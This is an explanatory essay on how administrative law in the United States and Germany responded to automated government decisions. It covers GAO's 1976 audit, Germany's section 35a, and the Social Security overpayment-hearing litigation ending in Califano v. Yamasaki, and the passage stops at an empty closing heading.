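# How administrative law adapted to earlier waves of computerised government

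## Government computers from the 1960s and the legal controls they met

Administrative law is the body of rules on how public officials make decisions and how the people affected can challenge them. It developed around human officials, who read a file, reached a result and could give reasons for it. From the 1960s onwards, governments in the United States, Germany, France, Britain and Australia gave computers a growing part of that work. Computers calculated pensions, issued tax bills and printed notices, and later compared whole files to find people whose records disagreed, a practice called data matching. Courts, tribunals, ombudsmen, auditors and legislatures then had to work out what the older rules required when no official had looked at the individual case.

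An automated decision here is an official action, such as a payment, bill or notice, that a computer issues without a person reviewing it first. The US General Accounting Office (GAO), the auditor that works for Congress, gave a detailed early description of such decisions in *Improvements Needed in Managing Automated Decisionmaking by Computers Throughout the Federal Government* (April 1976), when the practice was already about two decades old.

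Keller (1977), in *Problems Found With Government Acquisition and Use of Computers*, a GAO compilation, counted two federal computers in 1950, 531 in 1960 and about 9,500 in 1976. The Social Security Administration began using computers to pay old-age benefits in the late 1950s, and the Internal Revenue Service began using them to process tax returns in the early 1960s. By 1976 the two agencies were handling more than $84 billion in benefits and about 125 million returns a year. Between 1950 and 1977 the federal budget rose tenfold in cash terms, while the civilian workforce grew by only a quarter. Keller acknowledged that computers do not explain all of that gap, but some agencies could no longer have done their work without them.

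### How a mainframe office worked

Benefit offices mechanised their records long before they had computers. *Administering Social Security* (2010), a history in the agency's own bulletin, describes how officials in the 1930s gave each American worker a nine-digit number and how staff in a Baltimore warehouse punched records onto cards. Agencies later ran this system of numbered accounts and standard forms on mainframes, large central computers that each served a whole agency.

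Government computers in the 1960s did most of their work in batches. A local office took in a claim or a report of changed circumstances, and a clerk copied the facts onto a form divided into boxes, each holding a code, a date or an amount. Operators transferred the forms to punched cards or tape. The computer centre collected a day's or a week's worth, ran them through the program together, updated each person's record and printed the cheques, bills and notices. The clerk who met the claimant did not do the calculation, and any fact that had no box on the form was left out of it. Social Security's centre in Baltimore took data from about 1,300 offices, and the Veterans Administration's centre in Philadelphia prepared more than four million input documents in a year.

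The program could apply only fixed rules, which allow one result on given facts. Lawyers contrast such rules with discretion, the legal freedom to choose between outcomes. Programmers could directly code a rule such as "Pay the lower rate after six months", but not a discretionary one such as "Waive the debt if repayment would be unfair". When a case called for discretion, the agency had to send it to a person or replace the judgement with a test that the machine could run, such as a dollar limit.

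Agencies kept people involved mainly by having them review cases the computer set aside. In an example GAO gave, a purchasing program might automatically release every order under $5,000 and print out the larger ones for someone to check. When GAO asked agencies why they pulled cases out for review, they most often cited the size of the sum (43 times), followed by how critical the action was (28) and questions of eligibility (21). This arrangement catches expensive mistakes better than common ones. The Veterans Administration, for instance, audited education payments only above a set amount, and GAO thought this check had limited value because some kinds of transaction would never be reviewed.

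### The 1976 count of unreviewed decisions

No one in the federal government kept a list of these programs, and GAO found that they had "no established name". GAO called them "automated decisionmaking applications" and sent a questionnaire to 15 agencies that used computers heavily. The replies described 128 applications. For 35 of them, no one reviewed any of the output before it took effect, and for another 42, people reviewed a tenth of it or less.

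Together the 128 issued more than 1.7 billion unreviewed actions a year. These included 715 million payments or payment authorisations to members of the public, worth about $18.6 billion, and 19 million bills to the public, worth $3.3 billion. The rest included supply requisitions and orders for aircraft repairs. The total for the whole government was at least this high, since some agencies sent only representative examples and many could not supply volumes or dollar values.

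The count of 1.7 billion unreviewed actions is solid as a minimum, but how many of them were wrong is much less clear. GAO described the actions as "often wrong" in its cover summary, yet in the body of the same report it said it believed most of the decisions were correct, and it gave no overall error rate. The evidence of error came from 32 internal audit reports at seven agencies. Only 13 of those gave a dollar figure for the mistakes, and these came to tens of millions of dollars a year. GAO's larger figure, hundreds of millions, is closer to an informed guess because it rests on a judgement about what the other audits and the unaudited programs would have shown.

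GAO sorted the causes into software problems and data problems, and one of its examples involved both. The Veterans Administration paid more than 185,000 veterans in apprenticeships and other on-the-job training. The payment was supposed to fall every six months, on the assumption that the trainee's wages were rising. When a veteran's circumstances changed, a clerk filled in a supplementary form, and the program scheduled the reductions only if the clerk entered code 77 in a box headed "change reason". Auditors tested 121 of these forms and found 22 without the code, which officials blamed on new staff and fatigue. The program's designer had overlooked the need for a check for missing entries, so the program accepted the forms and kept paying at the highest rate throughout the training. The auditors put the potential overpayments at $700,000.

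Agencies could not rely on testing to find such faults in advance. Even the small Veterans Administration program for supplementary education awards had more than 1,100 lines of code and about 420 decision points, and most agencies could not be sure that their tests had run every line. GAO also surveyed data-processing professionals, and 251 of the 255 who answered about software rated poor communication between the people who specify, design and code a program as at least a moderate cause of error.

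A faulty program repeated its mistake until somebody changed it, and a known fault could go uncorrected for years. In 1969, Navy auditors found that a supply system was still counting cancelled orders as demand. The Navy command agreed but gave other work priority. It did not set up a high-priority project to fix the problem until June 1974, after GAO and the Defense Department had intervened. GAO estimated that the unneeded purchases and repairs cost about $10 million a year.

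The best routine safeguard GAO described was at Social Security, where a standing group took random samples of the computer's output and traced errors to their source. But the agency's new Supplemental Security Income program (a benefit for poor people who are old, blind or disabled) started without full monitoring.

### What the Office of Management and Budget did next

GAO wanted the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending and management, to make every agency identify its automated decision programs and examine enough of their output to see whether they were working properly. New programs would need independent design review, testing before use and periodic testing afterwards. GAO also asked the National Bureau of Standards for technical guidelines and wanted agencies' internal auditors to take part in design and testing.

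The agencies agreed more readily on the problem than on the remedy. In its draft, GAO had assigned the General Services Administration, which handled computer procurement, to set policy and collect reports, but that agency declined. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, which oversaw Social Security, objected that an inventory would produce an enormous volume of paper that no one could use. The Defense Department suggested keeping the findings but replacing the recommendations with a call for each agency to review its own procedures.

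On 29 May 1976, five weeks after GAO's report, OMB sent all agencies a memorandum that Keller's compilation describes as strongly worded, directing them to improve their controls and report back that autumn. OMB took longer to issue a general policy. In September 1977, Staats (1977) recorded in *Compilation of Recommendations to the Office of Management and Budget* that OMB was still working on a statement. OMB issued the policy, *Security of Federal Automated Information Systems* (1978), on 27 July 1978, some 27 months after GAO's report.

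By then the subject had become part of computer security. OMB defined "automated decisionmaking systems" as programs that issue cheques, requisition supplies or do similar work "with little human intervention", and listed them among its examples of a "sensitive application". Before using a sensitive application, agencies had to review its design, test it and have an official certify the result. They also had to commission an independent audit or evaluation at least every three years. Much of this matched what GAO had asked for, but OMB aimed the reviews and certificates more at security requirements than at whether the program applied the benefit rules correctly.

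In *Federal Information Systems Remain Highly Vulnerable* (1982), GAO judged the 1978 policy insufficient and found that agencies were doing little to carry it out. The report covers computer security in general, so it is only indirect evidence about benefit and billing programs. OMB replaced the 1978 policy in December 1985 with an appendix to a broader circular on federal information.

One part of government owed all of these duties to another. GAO acknowledged that bad decisions could harm individuals, but neither its recommendations nor OMB's policy gave a veteran or a pensioner a right to an explanation, a hearing or a correction. People had to seek those through controls that predated the computers.

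### Courts, tribunals, ombudsmen, auditors and legislatures

In judicial review, a court examines whether an official decision was lawful, not whether it was the best decision. Review begins when someone with a stake in the decision sues, usually by a deadline and often only after trying the agency's own appeals. The court can set the decision aside, order the agency to decide again, or declare a whole procedure unlawful. A ruling against the procedure matters most for automated decisions, because the agency must then change what it does for everyone. In the United States, a few named claimants can also bring a class action on behalf of everyone in their position.

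Someone whose only complaint is that the office counted the wrong month's wages is usually better served by merits review, in which a tribunal or appeal body considers the facts afresh and can replace the official's decision. An appeal is normally cheaper than a lawsuit, and the tribunal can set the correct amount itself. But its order usually covers only the person who appealed, so the agency can pay that person and leave the program as it was.

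An ombudsman is an independent official who investigates complaints about public bodies and recommends remedies. An ombudsman usually cannot order a remedy, so an agency can refuse. But an ombudsman can ask how a system works, notice when many complaints have the same cause, and criticise conduct that was lawful but unfair. Some can open an inquiry on their own initiative, while others must wait for a complaint.

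Auditors can investigate without a complaint. The 1921 Act that created GAO, as GAO (1976) explained in a document on computer procurement, requires its head to investigate the receipt and spending of public funds and to report to Congress with recommendations. Like an ombudsman, GAO could recommend a change to a benefit program but could not order one. Its mandate also shaped what it looked for. The 1976 report focuses on overpayments and unnecessary costs, and does not estimate how much money people should have received but did not.

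Legislation has the widest reach. A legislature can forbid a practice, require notice before a payment stops, create a new regulator, or make lawful what a court has just found unlawful. But no individual is entitled to start the process. It depends on political attention, which may come from a scandal, a court ruling or an auditor's report. In the early American example, that attention could focus on equipment. GAO sent Congress about 100 reports on computers between 1955 and 1965, and the resulting statute, the Brooks Act of 1965, dealt with how agencies bought, leased and shared their machines.

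Computers strained these controls because a single programming mistake could affect thousands of people. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that a family receives $40 a month for each child through the month the child turns 18. If a clerk misreads one birth date and stops a payment a month early, one family loses $40, complains, and gets it back. But if a programmer writes the same mistake into the code, every child's payments end a month early. If 6,000 children in the scheme turn 18 each year, 6,000 families lose $40 each, or $240,000 a year.

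Each of those families gets a tidy printed notice, sees only its own file, and has $40 at stake, far too little to pay for a lawyer. If one family in a hundred appeals and wins, the tribunal restores a total of $2,400, but the program makes the same mistake at the next run. The other 5,940 families would each have to notice the error and complain separately. A programmer could stop the loss for everyone by correcting a single line, whereas no single correction could fix thousands of scattered clerical errors. To repay the earlier families, the agency would also have to search its old files, and someone would need the power to make it do so.

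## Germany: official decisions printed by computer

From the 1950s, when West German authorities began to run bulk procedures on mainframes, lawyers disagreed about whether a notice produced by a computer was an official decision at all.

The question arose from the central concept of German administrative law, the administrative act (*Verwaltungsakt*), the usual form in which an authority settles a citizen's case. Permits, fee demands and refusals are all administrative acts. Ludwigs and Velling (2023), in *Vollautomatisierte Verwaltungsakte im deutschen Recht* ("Fully automated administrative acts in German law"), trace the concept to Otto Mayer, who in 1895 described an authoritative pronouncement that determines what the law is for a subject in an individual case. The modern statutory definition, which has the same core, covers any order, decision or other sovereign measure by which an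 authority settles an individual case under public law, with direct legal effect outside the authority.

The federal government's 1973 bill for a general Administrative Procedure Act, *Entwurf eines Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetzes (VwVfG)*, sets out the label's practical consequences. An administrative act takes effect once the authority has communicated it, normally even if it is legally flawed, and stays in effect until the authority or a court cancels it. A recipient who misses the deadline for a challenge usually has no right to have it cancelled. A paper that only looks like an administrative act binds nobody. If a fee demand printed by computer were only a paper of this kind, the authority could not enforce it and the recipient would have no decision to appeal against.

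### Whether a machine can make a decision

In *Über die Technisierung der Verwaltung* (On the Mechanisation of Administration, 1959), the jurist Karl Zeidler questioned whether a decision produced by a machine could be a sovereign measure. On this view, a sovereign measure requires a human act of will. An official who reads a file and signs an order intends that order, but when a machine processes a day's records, no one forms an intention about any particular person, so this essential element seems to be missing.

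Hans Peter Bull, who later became West Germany's first federal data protection commissioner, argued in *Verwaltung durch Maschinen* (Administration by Machines, 1964) that the responsible officials form the authority's will when they decide to hand a procedure over to the machine, and that this decision makes every resulting notice the authority's own. Ludwigs and Velling find this convincing, as do several later writers they cite. Bull's argument also makes it unnecessary to have a deeming provision, a clause that legally treats a computer's output as an official's decision.

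Bull's answer settles who is responsible, but the definition refers to an individual case, and officials who adopt a program decide about a whole class of cases in advance. This difference does no harm if the program only works out what the law already requires for each person. It matters a good deal if the law leaves something open, because nobody has then decided that point for the person concerned.

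In *Recht und Automation in der öffentlichen Verwaltung* (Law and Automation in Public Administration, 1966), Niklas Luhmann, a former civil servant who later became famous as a sociologist, focused more on which kinds of official work suit a computer than on the definition. He distinguished conditional programs, which attach a fixed consequence to a stated condition and suit computers, from purpose programs, which set a goal and leave officials to choose the means. The federal government drew a similar distinction in 1973.

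### The clauses on "automatic devices"

Parliament left the dispute unresolved in the Administrative Procedure Act of 25 May 1976. It assumed that authorities would issue administrative acts "with the help of automatic devices" and relaxed three duties for acts issued that way.

Section 37 ordinarily requires a written administrative act to identify the issuing authority and to carry the signature or printed name of its head, a deputy or a delegate. An authority that uses automatic devices may leave out the signature and name, but it must still identify itself, because a written act that does not show its issuer is void. The federal government did not extend this exception to mass-produced notices in general, so an office that typed many similar letters still had to put a name on each.

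The same section allows an authority to use codes only if the recipient can tell unambiguously from the explanations supplied what the authority has decided. Computers of the period often printed numbers and symbols in place of words, and the drafters wanted to prevent notices that only specialists could read. The federal government took the average recipient as the standard and expected no knowledge of data processing. It did expect people to look up codes in an enclosed key, relying on a Federal Administrative Court ruling of July 1972. The rule on codes is the only special rule for automatic devices written for the recipient's benefit.

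Section 28 requires an authority to give a person an opportunity to comment on the facts that matter to a decision before it issues an act that interferes with that person's rights. The authority may skip this hearing where the circumstances do not call for it, and the Act lists examples. Most concern a feature of the case, such as danger from delay or a deadline that a hearing would put at risk, but one depends only on how the act is produced and covers acts that the authority wants to issue with the help of automatic devices.

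Section 39 requires an authority to give the essential factual and legal reasons for a written act. The federal government linked this duty to the Federal Constitutional Court's case law, under which people need to know the reasons for an interference with their rights to defend those rights properly. However, an authority that uses automatic devices may omit reasons if the circumstances of the individual case do not call for them. The drafters mainly had in mind printed form notices that anyone could understand without further explanation.

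These clauses were worded generally, but the Act did not apply to the tax offices or to most of the benefit system, including pensions, housing benefit and social assistance.

### The test of a single possible result

In its notes on the signature clause, the federal government went further than the clause itself. It wrote that an authority could properly leave the "decision" on an administrative act to a machine only if an official had responsibly established or checked the data, and if those data allowed only one possible content for the act, so that no responsible evaluation remained. The drafters put "decision" in quotation marks, perhaps because a few pages earlier they had explained a decision as any forming of an authority's will towards outsiders.

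This led to a dispute over whether computer-printed acts needed a signature. A signature proves that the responsible official issued the act knowingly and willingly, and it shows the recipient who is answerable. Some jurists thought an act without one was invalid. The government argued that if the law and the checked facts already determine the result, a signature neither improves the act nor adds any legal guarantee, so insisting on one would be "empty formalism".

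Suppose a regulation charges hauliers DM 40 for an annual permit plus DM 15 for each lorry. An official checks one firm's registration papers and enters six lorries. The program calculates 40 + (6 × 15) = DM 130 and prints the demand. Any official who applied the regulation correctly would have to demand the same amount, and a name at the foot of the page would not make the sum more reliable.

Suppose that the regulation also allows the office to reduce the fee where full payment would be unfair. A fire destroys two of the lorries a week after the permit begins, and the firm asks for a reduction. The office could take off the DM 30 for the two lorries and demand DM 100. It could waive more because the firm has lost much of its income, or refuse because the firm was insured. Any of these decisions can be lawful if an official weighs the relevant circumstances. A programmer could make the computer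 deduct DM 15 for every destroyed lorry, but the regulation contains no such rule, and no one would have exercised the discretion it grants.

The test appeared only in the explanatory notes. None of the three clauses limited automatic devices to cases with one possible result, and before 2017 writers disagreed about whether an authority could fully automate a decision that involved discretion.

### Whether citizens lost real protection

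One objection to these clauses is that they took safeguards away from citizens because the safeguards were awkward for computers. The federal government itself provided some of the evidence for this when it described the signature exception as a relief made in the interest of automation. According to Ludwigs and Velling, the main early justification for dispensing with the procedural rights was that the machines had little memory. That limitation has no bearing on what the recipient of a notice needs.

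The objection is weak for signatures because of the government's argument against empty formality, but that argument does not apply to hearings, where the objection is much stronger. A calculation with only one possible result can still be wrong if the facts entered are wrong, and a hearing lets the person comment on those facts. If the haulier had sold a lorry before the permit year began and the papers were out of date, an official could sign the demand for DM 130 without noticing. A letter asking the firm to confirm that it had six lorries would probably reveal the mistake. The American veterans' overpayments that GAO described also began with a wrongly completed form, not a difficult judgement.

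The effect of the exception to the duty to give reasons depends largely on how an authority uses it. A haulier who receives a demand reading "permit DM 40, six lorries at DM 15, total DM 130" can see how the total was calculated, and a further paragraph would add little. If the demand reads only "DM 130", the haulier has nothing to check, and the proviso about the individual case should then require reasons.

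Citizens kept other protections. All three exceptions are optional, so an authority may still sign its decisions, hear the citizen and give reasons. It must still investigate the facts on its own initiative, including those in the citizen's favour. The 1973 bill also gave participants, for the first time, a general right to see their own files, with no exception for computers. But another clause prevented citizens from having an act cancelled merely because of a procedural error if the authority could not have reached any other decision. The Bundesregierung confined this clause to decisions without discretion, the same class it considered suitable for machines, so the haulier would have to show that the sum was wrong. Citizens could still have an error corrected after the notice arrived, but they lost some of the means of preventing it.

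### Section 35a and the end of the official's check

The 1976 Act was written on the assumption that a person would establish the facts and the machine would then apply the rule. German writers call this partial automation. In full automation, as Ludwigs and Velling explain, the system also collects, evaluates and verifies the facts. Parliament dealt with full automation in a 2016 law on modernising taxation. The government's draft of December 2015 covered only tax notices. In May 2016 the Bundestag's finance committee added one clause for general administration (section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act) and another for social security. All three provisions took effect on 1 January 2017.

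Section 35a, as reproduced in lexmea's online copy of the *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, allows an authority to issue an administrative act entirely by automatic devices if a legal provision permits this and the authority has neither discretion (*Ermessen*) nor a margin of assessment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*). An authority has discretion when it may choose what to do once a rule's conditions are met, and a margin of assessment when the courts leave it the final judgement on whether they are met. The finance committee reasoned that both require a human act of will, a narrower form of the point Zeidler made in 1959.

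A legal provision must permit each use, so an authority cannot automate a procedure based only on its internal guidelines. The provision can be a statute, a regulation or a bylaw, but it must be a statute if the matter is essential to fundamental rights. According to Ludwigs and Velling, one practical reason for the requirement is that software slows down legal change. When parliament amends a rule, programmers have to rebuild the part of the system that applies it, and the drafters wanted lawmakers to choose where to accept that delay. The requirement also fits Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which restricts solely automated decisions. Critics have called section 35a formalistic and hostile to electronic government.

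Federal road traffic law allows people to register vehicles online, and regulations have extended full automation to the standard registration procedures for private individuals. Since June 2020, the states' agreement on the broadcasting contribution, the charge that funds public broadcasters, has also allowed fully automated notices.

The parallel clauses for tax and social security (section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code and section 31a of Book X of the Social Code) are looser because they do not require a further provision for each procedure. They allow full automation as long as there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. Tax notices are by far the most important application in practice, so the stricter rule covers the smaller part of the work.

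Section 35a put half of the government's 1973 test into the Act. The requirement of a single result became a ban on automating discretion. Parliament dropped the requirement that an official first establish or check the facts, because full automation omits that step. Its weaker replacement, in section 24, obliges an authority that uses automatic devices to take account of relevant facts that a person reports and that the automatic procedure would not have picked up. An official then handles the case. Tax returns have a designated field for this, and the system passes the case to an official if the taxpayer enters something there that the taxpayer thinks calls for one.

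Taxpayers can therefore take their own cases out of automated processing, which the hauliers in the earlier example could not do. But the safeguard works only for people who know that their case is unusual and say so in the right place, so it does not help someone whose data are wrong in a file they have never seen.

Ludwigs and Velling use the new duty to ask whether the exceptions of 1976 are still justified. Computer memory is no longer scarce, so the old argument no longer applies. However, they do not call every use of the exceptions unlawful. They think section 24 meets the concerns about skipping the hearing, and that a missing signature is harmless if the notice states that a machine produced it. They think the exception on reasons is no longer needed, since automated notices usually fall under other exceptions, such as the one for applications granted in full. Ulrich Stelkens, another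 administrative lawyer, calls that exception "dead law".

### Disputed cases, rulings and proposals up to 2026

In practice, it is harder than in the haulier example to tell whether the law allows one result or several. Sometimes the law grants discretion but only one choice would be lawful on the facts, which German lawyers call a reduction of discretion to zero. Ludwigs and Velling would allow full automation in such cases only if the reduction follows from something general, such as binding guidelines for all similar cases. A reduction that follows from one person's circumstances would not qualify, because somebody has to recognise those circumstances first.

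Vague statutory terms raise the opposite difficulty. Suppose a permit depends on whether the applicant is "reliable". A court may hold that the word has one correct meaning and review the authority's answer in full, which leaves the authority no margin of assessment. Read literally, section 35a then allows a machine to decide, although applying the word may take as much judgement as any discretionary choice. Several writers want to exclude such decisions too. Ludwigs and Velling object that the wording does not support this, though they expect most complicated cases to go to officials anyway because of the duty in section 24. The tax and social security clauses work better here, because a difficult term is itself a reason for an official to take the case.

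Parliament could still allow a computer to make discretionary decisions in a particular field, subject to the constitution, because section 35a is an ordinary statute and more specific statutes override it. Ludwigs and Velling therefore describe section 35a's exclusion of discretion as a warning to lawmakers.

Thirteen of the sixteen German states have copied section 35a or apply it by reference. Bremen and Thuringia had no such rule in 2023, so the old dispute over the human act of will was still relevant there. Bavaria's digital law of July 2022 takes a different approach. It requires authorities to check fully automatic systems regularly for suitability, objectivity and economy, and demands control measures and legal protection wherever an administration uses artificial intelligence. Its wording does not rule out automated discretion.

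The later rulings that Ludwigs and Velling cite have mostly confirmed the established position. In December 2021 the Higher Administrative Court of North Rhine-Westphalia reached a result in line with Bull's 1964 answer. Three months earlier, it had explained the clause on automated broadcasting notices as a consequence of section 35a. As they report it, neither ruling changed the limit on automating discretionary decisions.

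In 2023, Ludwigs and Velling treated self-learning algorithms as a stage that German administration had not yet reached. Such algorithms can produce results that their makers did not expect and that are hard to reconstruct. Section 35a has no rule about this, because it limits automation by the type of decision, whatever technology is used. A learning system that issued permits with only one lawful outcome would meet the section's requirement that the decision involve no discretion, even if no one could explain its errors.

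The reforms of 2025 and 2026 have not changed that limit. Bitkom's *Modernisierungsagenda für Staat und Verwaltung* (2025), a set of proposals from the digital industry's association, includes an item on fully automated administrative acts. But when the Bundestag's interior committee revised a bill amending the Administrative Procedure Act in May 2026, it concentrated on communication and proposed no change to section 35a. Its *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses (4. Ausschuss)* (2026) recommends that authorities and citizens should normally deal with each other electronically and that an ordinary electronic document, such as an email, should generally satisfy a requirement of written form. The rules on written form take effect on 1 July 2027, according to a progress report by the Bundesregierung (2026).

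Under another plan, announced by the federal ministry for digital affairs (BMDS), families will receive child benefit without applying for it. This could increase the number of decisions that start without a citizen's request. Austria is only now moving towards permitting fully automated decisions, as Germany did in 2017. Its procedural law still requires a person to approve each decision, according to the Austrian Bundeskanzleramt's notes to a draft that would change this.

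## American Social Security: recovering overpayments without a hearing

The American cases were about whether Social Security could reduce someone's monthly cheque before hearing their objections. Unlike in the German debate, no one disputed that its letters were official decisions.

### Hearings before and after a benefit stops

Due process is the constitutional right to fair procedure, including notice and a hearing, before government takes away a protected interest. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a case brought by New York City welfare recipients, the Supreme Court held that due process requires officials to offer a hearing before they cut off welfare. Officials must give recipients timely notice with detailed reasons, and let them speak to the decision-maker in person and question witnesses against them. The decision-maker must be impartial and must state the reasons for the decision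 and the evidence behind it. Recipients may bring a lawyer, but the government need not provide one. The Court's main concern was that people wrongly cut off welfare would have nothing to live on while they waited for the dispute to be resolved.

The Court declined to extend this rule to disability insurance in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In March 1972 he filled in a questionnaire from the state agency that monitored his condition. The agency collected reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, told him by letter that his disability seemed to have ended, considered his written reply, and ended his benefits after July. He could have a hearing only after that. The Court found this procedure sufficient, by six votes to two, because disability insurance does not depend on need and doctors can usually put the important evidence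 in writing.

Judges now had to weigh three factors: the private interest at stake; the risk that the existing procedure would produce a wrong result, together with the probable value of extra safeguards; and the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied these factors to overpayments in *Elliott v. Weinberger* (1977).

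Suppose a widow receives $200 a month in old-age benefits. A computer compares her benefit record with her employer's wage report, finds that she earned more than the yearly limit, and calculates that the agency paid her $600 too much. It prints a letter telling her that the agency will withhold $50 a month for a year.

Her interest is a quarter of her monthly benefit. The agency will repay her if it is wrong, but in the 1970s the hearing came almost a year after withholding began, and by then she would have gone without most of the $600. The Ninth Circuit ranked this kind of interest between those in *Goldberg* and *Eldridge*, because most people in her position could fall back on welfare.

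The second factor depends on what she disputes. If the employer reported another woman's wages under her number, her pay slips will show it, and an official can check them without meeting her. But if she accepts the figure and says a clerk told her she could work and keep the cheques, the official has to decide whether to believe her, and a written form is a poor basis for that.

The third factor is the burden on the agency, which has to pay for a hearing and wait for its money. If the hearing takes two months to arrange, the agency pays out $100 that it could have withheld, but it can deduct the same $100 from later cheques. It had more to lose in a case like Eldridge's, where the whole benefit was in dispute and the recipient might never be able to repay it. The Ninth Circuit reasoned similarly and required a prior hearing when someone asked the agency to forgive a debt, but ordinarily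 not when someone disputed the amount.

### The launch of Supplemental Security Income

The agency was meanwhile starting a large new program in which payments could go wrong in many ways. Congress created Supplemental Security Income (SSI) in 1972 to replace state-run assistance for the old, blind and disabled poor. Before the first payments in January 1974, the Social Security Administration had to convert the records of more than three million people from 1,350 state and local jurisdictions. GAO's *Flaws in Controls Over the Supplemental Security Income Computerized System* (1979) reports that each jurisdiction had its own eligibility rules, files and accounts. Essential facts about eligibility were missing in many cases.

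Congress also kept changing the rules. In the six months before the launch, it required states to top up the federal payment so that no one would receive less than in December 1973. The day before the launch, it raised the benefit and tightened the conditions for disabled people to transfer from the state rolls.

An SSI payment depends on the recipient's other income, and more than half of the recipients also drew Social Security insurance benefits, which the same agency paid from a separate computer system. The agency therefore set up an automatic exchange, a form of internal data matching, to send the SSI system the amounts of those benefits.

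GAO estimated that weaknesses in this exchange had caused about $20 million in erroneous payments among the cases on file in September 1978. About $6.4 million came from failures to verify identity. Staff could override a mismatch in a name or number, and if the SSI system received no reply within about 45 days, it could pay without one. Another $6.3 million occurred because the exchange covered only a person's current insurance benefit, so staff had to enter earlier months by hand. The remaining $7.2 million involved people who had claimed both benefits at once and whose insurance details did not always reach the SSI record.

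These estimates came from a random sample of 39,075 records, about one in a hundred. In 297 of them, the system had paid without verification. For 133 of these, the insurance system had sent a reply, but it had gone missing or had never entered the SSI system. GAO found wrong payments in 37 of the 297 cases and projected a total of $5.2 million. The 37 cases represent about 3,700 people, which works out to about $1,400 each, or nearly seven months of the basic federal benefit of $208.20 a month.

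The total was less than a tenth of one per cent of the $29.1 billion that SSI had paid out in five years. But it is a minimum, because the sample could not include similar mistakes that the agency had already corrected. It is therefore a poor guide to how badly the system worked in its first months.

GAO's tests of the live system are more direct evidence of weak controls. Its auditors entered almost 5,000 test transactions from 28 offices, and more than a quarter of the controls they tested did not work properly. Any user could override many of the others. The auditors restarted a dead person's benefit at $189.40 a month and awarded the same amount to someone who did not exist.

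### What the agency did before withholding money

The lawsuits over hearings arose in the older insurance programs rather than in SSI. These programs pay retired workers, disabled workers and the families of workers who have died. Section 204 of the Social Security Act requires the agency to recover their overpayments, usually by reducing later benefits. It also forbids recovery from a person who was "without fault" if recovery would defeat the purpose of the program or be "against equity and good conscience". Under the agency's regulations, recovery defeats the purpose of the program if the person needs the money for ordinary living expenses. It is against equity and good conscience if the person gave something up because of the payment, for example by letting private hospital insurance lapse in the mistaken belief that federal cover would replace it.

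A person could request reconsideration, disputing that the agency had overpaid, or request a waiver, asking the agency to forgive the debt.

Evelyn Elliott had to ask the state of Hawaii for emergency welfare after the agency withheld her payment for June 1972. She and five others sued with the help of the Legal Aid Society of Hawaii. The federal district court in Hawaii described their cases in *Elliott v. Weinberger* (1974). In three of the cases, the agency had relied on earnings reports that the recipients had filed themselves. Elliott had received both retirement and disability benefits when she was entitled only to disability benefits. The agency told Raymond Gaines that he had received "duplicate payments", and gave Nancy Yamasaki no reason beyond "a processing error".

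The agency decided on its own that it had overpaid someone and then sent a form letter. Most people had 30 days to respond before withholding began, but at first those who had filed earnings reports had no such period. If someone requested reconsideration or a waiver, officials reviewed the papers. If they refused the request, the agency started withholding, and only then could the person see an independent hearing examiner. All six plaintiffs went to their local office within 30 days, but no one there told them about the forms for reconsideration or waiver.

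Fannie Buffington, in Washington state, was one of those who had no time to object. The agency wrote to her on 3 October 1973 that it had overpaid her by $78.60 because of her husband's earnings. Her next cheque was for $11.30 instead of $89.90. She asked for reconsideration, and the agency took until July 1974 to refuse.

Figures that the agency gave the Hawaii court suggested that people who objected were often right. The agency had found about 1.25 million overpayments in 1970, and people had contested about 12,000 of them. It reversed itself in 8,250 cases after a paper review and in another 560 after a hearing, so about 73% of the challengers won. People with good grounds are more likely to object, so this rate cannot be applied to all the overpayment findings. The known reversals were 0.7% of the 1.25 million. The government later told the Supreme Court that 12,000 was much too low.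 It said that about 40,000 people a year requested reconsideration or waiver, and that about half received a waiver after a paper review.

### From Hawaii to the Supreme Court

On 4 February 1974, Judge Samuel King held that due process required an oral hearing before the government withheld benefits, both on whether there had been an overpayment and on whether to waive it. His ruling covered old-age and disability beneficiaries in Hawaii. In October a federal court in Washington state ruled similarly in the case of Buffington and Frances Biner. Its ruling covered a nationwide class of people on old-age and survivors' benefits, except in Hawaii and eastern Pennsylvania, where similar suits were under way. In the Pennsylvania suit, *Mattern v. Weinberger* (1975), the court also required prior hearings.

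The Ninth Circuit upheld the two western rulings in 1975. After deciding *Eldridge*, the Supreme Court told the appeals courts to reconsider, and in 1977 the Ninth Circuit narrowed its position to the one described above. It still required a prior hearing in a dispute about the debt itself if the outcome depended on whether the claimant was telling the truth.

The U.S. Supreme Court decided the case on 20 June 1979 as *Califano v. Yamasaki*. Yamasaki's name had replaced Elliott's because Elliott had died in 1973. The Court held without dissent that anyone who asks in writing for a waiver must be offered an oral hearing before the agency starts to withhold money. People who only dispute the overpayment have no such right, even in the rare case that depends on credibility.

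The right to a hearing on waiver comes from section 204, which provides that "there shall be no" recovery from people who qualify, so the agency has to decide correctly before it takes the money. To judge fault, officials must consider a person's good faith, intelligence and physical and mental condition, and the Court did not see how they could do this without meeting the person. Because the statute settled the question, the Court did not decide whether the Constitution also required a hearing on waiver. For disputes about the overpayment itself, it held that neither the statute nor due process required a hearing before recovery.

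Yamasaki thus won a statutory right, which Congress could change. The right applied to old-age, survivors' and disability insurance. In a footnote, the Court contrasted section 204 with the SSI law of the time, which required the head of the department to make whatever provision "he finds appropriate".

The evidence that hearings corrected many mistakes was weaker than the Court suggested. To comply with the lower courts' orders, the agency had held about 2,000 short personal conferences between January 1977 and October 1978, and had reversed its decision after 30 of them. The Court took these reversals, 1.5% of the total, as confirmation that officials misjudge some cases on paper. At $500 each, roughly the average overpayment in 1977, the reversals were worth $15,000, or $7.50 per conference. If the Court had relied on the third *Eldridge* factor, the government could have argued that the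 conferences cost more than they saved. That argument is weaker against a statute that forbids recovery from anyone who qualifies for a waiver, and the Court described due process as "more tolerant" than the statute's wording.

The Court also approved the nationwide class action and the use of injunctions. This mattered because few people would have hired a lawyer over a debt like Buffington's, and the legal question was the same for everyone. But the new right helped only those who asked for a waiver. In 1977, 3.4% of the old-age and survivors' beneficiaries facing recovery asked for one.

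### What part computers played

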